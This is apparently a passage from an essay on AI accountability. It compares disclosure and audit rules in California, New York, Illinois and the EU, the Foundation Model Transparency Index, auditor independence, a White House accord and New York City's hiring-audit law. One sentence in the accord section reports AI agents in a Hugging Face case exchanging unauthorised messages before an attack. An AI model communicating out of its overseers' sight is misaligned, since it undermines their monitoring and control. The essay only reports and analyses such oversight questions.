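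In the EU, AI companies give more safety information to the regulator than to the public. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training, unless an exception applies. Companies that signed the General-Purpose AI Code and have the most capable models also give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

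| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | AI Act and Code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Main duties January 2028 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office, sometimes published in summary |
| Outside check | Not required | Not required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation for signatories, with exceptions |
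| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American documents tell a rejected job applicant almost nothing about discrimination, because they concern catastrophic risks such as mass deaths.

A company that writes its own safety framework can also change it. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for this, because a careful company that pauses alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. But Anthropic did not need anyone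 outside the company to accept that argument before it dropped the pledge.

SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general cannot veto the change. Illinois will also fine developers that break their own frameworks. The fines make the promises in those frameworks more credible, but give lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer ones.

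### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of what companies disclose is an index compiled by academic researchers. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), was published in December 2025 and scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and effects. One indicator is whether a company discloses its five main sources of licensed data.

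The researchers asked 13 companies to submit reports on their practices, and seven did. The researchers gathered information on the other six by using AI agents to search and people to check each result. Companies could clarify their practices before the scores became final.

| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
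| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release.

The fall from 58 overstates how much companies retreated. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators, "raise[d] the bar" for several of them, and added new companies, including the two that scored lowest. Still, some of the retreat was real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was the third highest.

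Five large American developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that such companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a high one. Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is a correlation among 13 companies, and those already inclined to disclose may have been more willing to sign.

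A high score shows that a company disclosed information, but not that the information is true or that the model is safe. Even long system cards can be hard to check. For example, if a test's questions were in a model's training data, a good result may reflect memory rather than ability. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so an outsider might not know which published results to discount.

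### The auditor's client and yardstick in Illinois

An auditor with access to internal records can check some things that readers cannot. Of the three states, only Illinois requires such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to a company from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

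The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier safety. Under the engrossed bill, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no notes.

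Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report identifies the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and any material departures from the law's requirements. The bill also lets the developer redact the copy that the attorney general requests. Another clause refers to unredacted reports held by officials, so they may sometimes obtain one, but the bill does not clearly entitle them to it.

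Even with a ban on paying for a result, an auditor who wants the contract again has a reason to please the developer, which can hire a different firm next year. "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a large experiment that tested how much such pressure matters. It took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Reports were much more truthful under the new system, and the plants reduced their pollution.

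Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so the results may not fully apply. But they suggest that Illinois should worry about who hires the auditor as well as the auditor's qualifications. The engrossed bill already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, and the state could add audit fees to that charge and assign the auditors itself. But few firms understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and some of those also advise the developers.

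A harder problem is that developers largely write the standard they are audited against. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the auditor's task as assessing whether the developer "has substantially complied with the Act's requirements". The main requirement is that the developer publish and follow its own framework.

Suppose one company promises not to release a model that raises novices' success at a hazardous laboratory step by more than three percentage points, then releases one that raises it by four. A second company promises only to "take appropriate measures" and releases a model that raises it by ten (all figures are invented). The auditor would have to report that the first company broke its promise and might well find that the second had complied. Readers could notice the difference by comparing the two frameworks, but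 the auditor has no common limit to apply to both. European auditors will face much the same difficulty if JTC 21's risk management standard lets providers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers against safety criteria. In its early form, it offered certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but if a certifier were too lenient, people harmed by a model would find it harder to win damages in those lawsuits. Illinois's engrossed bill offers no such protection and leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place.

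AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, rules on their independence and a way for people to report misconduct. A register would let an employee or a civil society group complain about an auditor who approved everything, though it would not define what counts as safe. Illinois could add a register without changing the rest of its law.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

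On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and stop it from hacking other systems.
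2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord at length. None of its four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to a regulator. The forum, in Bovens's sense, is a committee of the company's own directors. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, which most regulators cannot do, but their first duty is to the company rather than to people outside it.

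The accord also sets no common standard for audits. The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a method, and the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. These meetings could produce useful tests quickly, because the engineers who attend know the systems. But they could also become a standards committee without consumer groups, national votes or a public enquiry.

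In November, Desai (2026) criticised the accord in *Schellman CEO* for not defining who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore hire the firm that helped design its controls to audit them, agree on a narrow scope and advertise the favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter qualifications for auditors could bring it business. But her objection is sound, and any company could answer it by publishing its auditor's name, the auditor's other contracts with the company and the scope of the audit.

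The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI made a more ambitious promise, to let third-party evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator could notice problems that a yearly audit would miss. In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages about six weeks before the attack. An outsider with access to the same logs might have pressed for an earlier response.

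Someone who works beside the same engineers every day may also come to see things as they do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly addresses this by limiting how long the inspectors it stations at power plants can stay at one site. These inspectors work for a public agency that can order a plant to shut down. An evaluator invited by an AI company depends on that company for access, and the company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. The promise would be worth more if the evaluator could publish concerns, or take them to a regulator, without the company's permission.

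### What New York City learned from compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside audits of hiring software since July 2023 and is the best-studied test of what such a requirement achieves. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor examine it each year, publish a summary of the result and tell candidates about the tool.

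The auditor calculates "impact ratios" for sex and for race or ethnicity by comparing selection rates, as the 80% rule does. If the software advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75, below that rule's threshold of 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that, under the city's guidance, employers need not act on the result.

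For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found that 18 employers (about 5%) had published audits and 13 (about 3%) had posted notices to candidates.

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives its score half the weight and splits the other half between an interview and a test, so it needs an audit. The other gives equal weight to the score and an interview, and uses nothing else, so it does not need one. Outsiders cannot see these weights. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because a missing audit may mean that the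 employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is breaking it.

Employers also have a reason to withhold a bad audit. The largest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but the published audits would look much the same if employers with poor results had withheld theirs.

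An auditor can also follow the city's guidance and miss a disparity. Most employers rent their software, and the guidance lets the supplier pool data from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the city does not distinguish between pooled ratios and ratios for each position. An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
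|---|---|---|---|
| Sales jobs | 210 of 600 (35%) | 175 of 350 (50%) | 0.70 |
| Engineering jobs | 28 of 400 (7%) | 65 of 650 (10%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 238 of 1,000 (23.8%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 0.99 |

Women do worse in both kinds of job. The pooled figure does not show this because most women applied for the sales jobs, where the software selected a higher share of both men and women. An honest auditor could therefore publish a ratio of 0.99. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

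The law's designers hoped that job seekers would use the audits to choose where to apply. But the city has no central collection of audits, so candidates have to search each employer's website. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which discusses the same study, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the audits and notices. Someone who needs work may also apply regardless of the ratio in an employer's audit.

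That leaves enforcement to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which relied on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025:

- City staff reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's team found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.
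- Of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline, 75% went to the wrong place and never reached the department.
- Staff did not use the department's own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

The 17 problems were only potential violations. But employers' discretion over whether the law applies can't explain the gap between one and 17, because both teams looked at companies that had already published audits. The gap suggests that the city's reviewers missed problems that a closer reading would have caught.

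The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* told clients to expect the department to be more aggressive in its enforcement generally, after its funding and staff increased under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. Whether stronger enforcement extends to hiring software will depend partly on whether the department looks for violations itself instead of waiting for applicants to discover them.

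### Fines and complaints under the AI Act

The European Commission can impose much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, usually in steps. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model through an interface or the source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can then order the provider to correct a breach or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

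A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses a request or denies access to a model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the limit is €600 million. A $3 million fine in Illinois would be 0.015% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and its managers could easily treat it as a business expense.

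The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider by the start of December 2026. A fine in the first four months of enforcement would have been very fast. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million almost two years after opening the case. It does not have to announce every request for information, so it may have used its milder powers without the public knowing. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

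The Act gives people outside government several ways to start a case, but few ways to make an authority finish it:

| Who | What they can trigger | What they cannot demand |
|---|---|---|
| Any person or organisation | A complaint to a national market surveillance authority | A decision or a fine |
| A company that builds on a general-purpose model | A complaint to the AI Office about the model's provider | A particular penalty |
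| The Commission's scientific panel | An alert about systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation | An order against the provider |
| A person subject to certain high-risk decisions | An explanation from the organisation that used the system | A new decision under the Act |
| A recognised consumer organisation | A court action on behalf of consumers | Compensation where the law gives consumers no claim to it |

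A rejected job applicant can complain about hiring software to the national authority, which must take her complaint into account. European data protection law also lets her go to court if the data protection authority does not deal with a complaint or report on its progress within three months. The AI Act does not add a similar right. Her right to an explanation should be useful from December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin, because it could supply the evidence a complaint needs. Collective actions are less likely to help her because they protect consumers, and she was applying for a job.

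A civil society group that finds a fault in a general-purpose model has no formal right to complain to the AI Office. It can instead try to persuade someone else to act by writing to officials, giving evidence to members of the scientific panel, or working with a smaller company that builds on the model and has that right.

Americans have even less control over enforcement of the frontier laws. The engrossed Illinois bill lets only the attorney general seek the main civil penalties and expressly provides no private right to sue. New York's law contains the same bar, as Wilson Sonsini notes. California also lets only its attorney general seek civil penalties, but its law has no equally explicit bar and lets covered employees sue over retaliation. A group that catches a company breaking its published framework can give the evidence to the attorney general, who may decide not to act.

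There are good reasons to limit private lawsuits. A public official can weigh many cases together, and companies that fear a suit over every sentence in a system card will write shorter ones. But an elected attorney general may be reluctant to pursue a large local employer. Requiring officials to answer well-supported complaints with written reasons would let them decide whether to act while making inaction visible.

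### Discipline or paperwork

Supporters of disclosure and audits believe that companies behave better when they know somebody will check. The Transparency Index offers some evidence for this. Its researchers used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024 but asked companies to submit reports the second time, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Public attention can evidently lead companies to disclose facts they would otherwise withhold, although some of those facts were no longer public a year later. The American laws at least require companies to publish the main documents, and prosecutors and employees can then hold a company to what it promised in its framework.

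Sceptics argue that companies learn to produce the documents and carry on as before, and that a clean audit makes it harder to object. Evidence from New York supports much of this. Few employers published audits, nearly all the published results looked good, and the city rarely questioned them. The law required audits to measure unequal treatment but set no limit on it. The evidence doesn't rule out an effect on employers, though, because some may have replaced a biased tool before an auditor saw it, and the researchers could not have observed that.

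The comptroller's review is a better guide to what should change. Its reviewers looked at the same documents as the city and found far more potential problems. The repeat measurements in Gujarat were meant to catch missed problems in roughly the same way. The AI Office and the Illinois attorney general could have independent experts repeat a small random sample of evaluations each year. Auditors would not know which of their reports would be checked, so even a small sample could influence all their reports at a modest cost.

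In New York, even a perfectly accurate audit with an impact ratio of 0.5 would not by itself oblige the employer to stop using the software, though other laws may. Since December 2025, New York State's Human Rights Law has expressly recognised claims based on discriminatory effects, even without intent to discriminate, but employers can still defend a tool as necessary for the job. Illinois regulates the result more directly. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation there to use AI in employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, as the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. A rejected applicant in either state could use an audit as evidence if the employer had published it and she knew to look for it.
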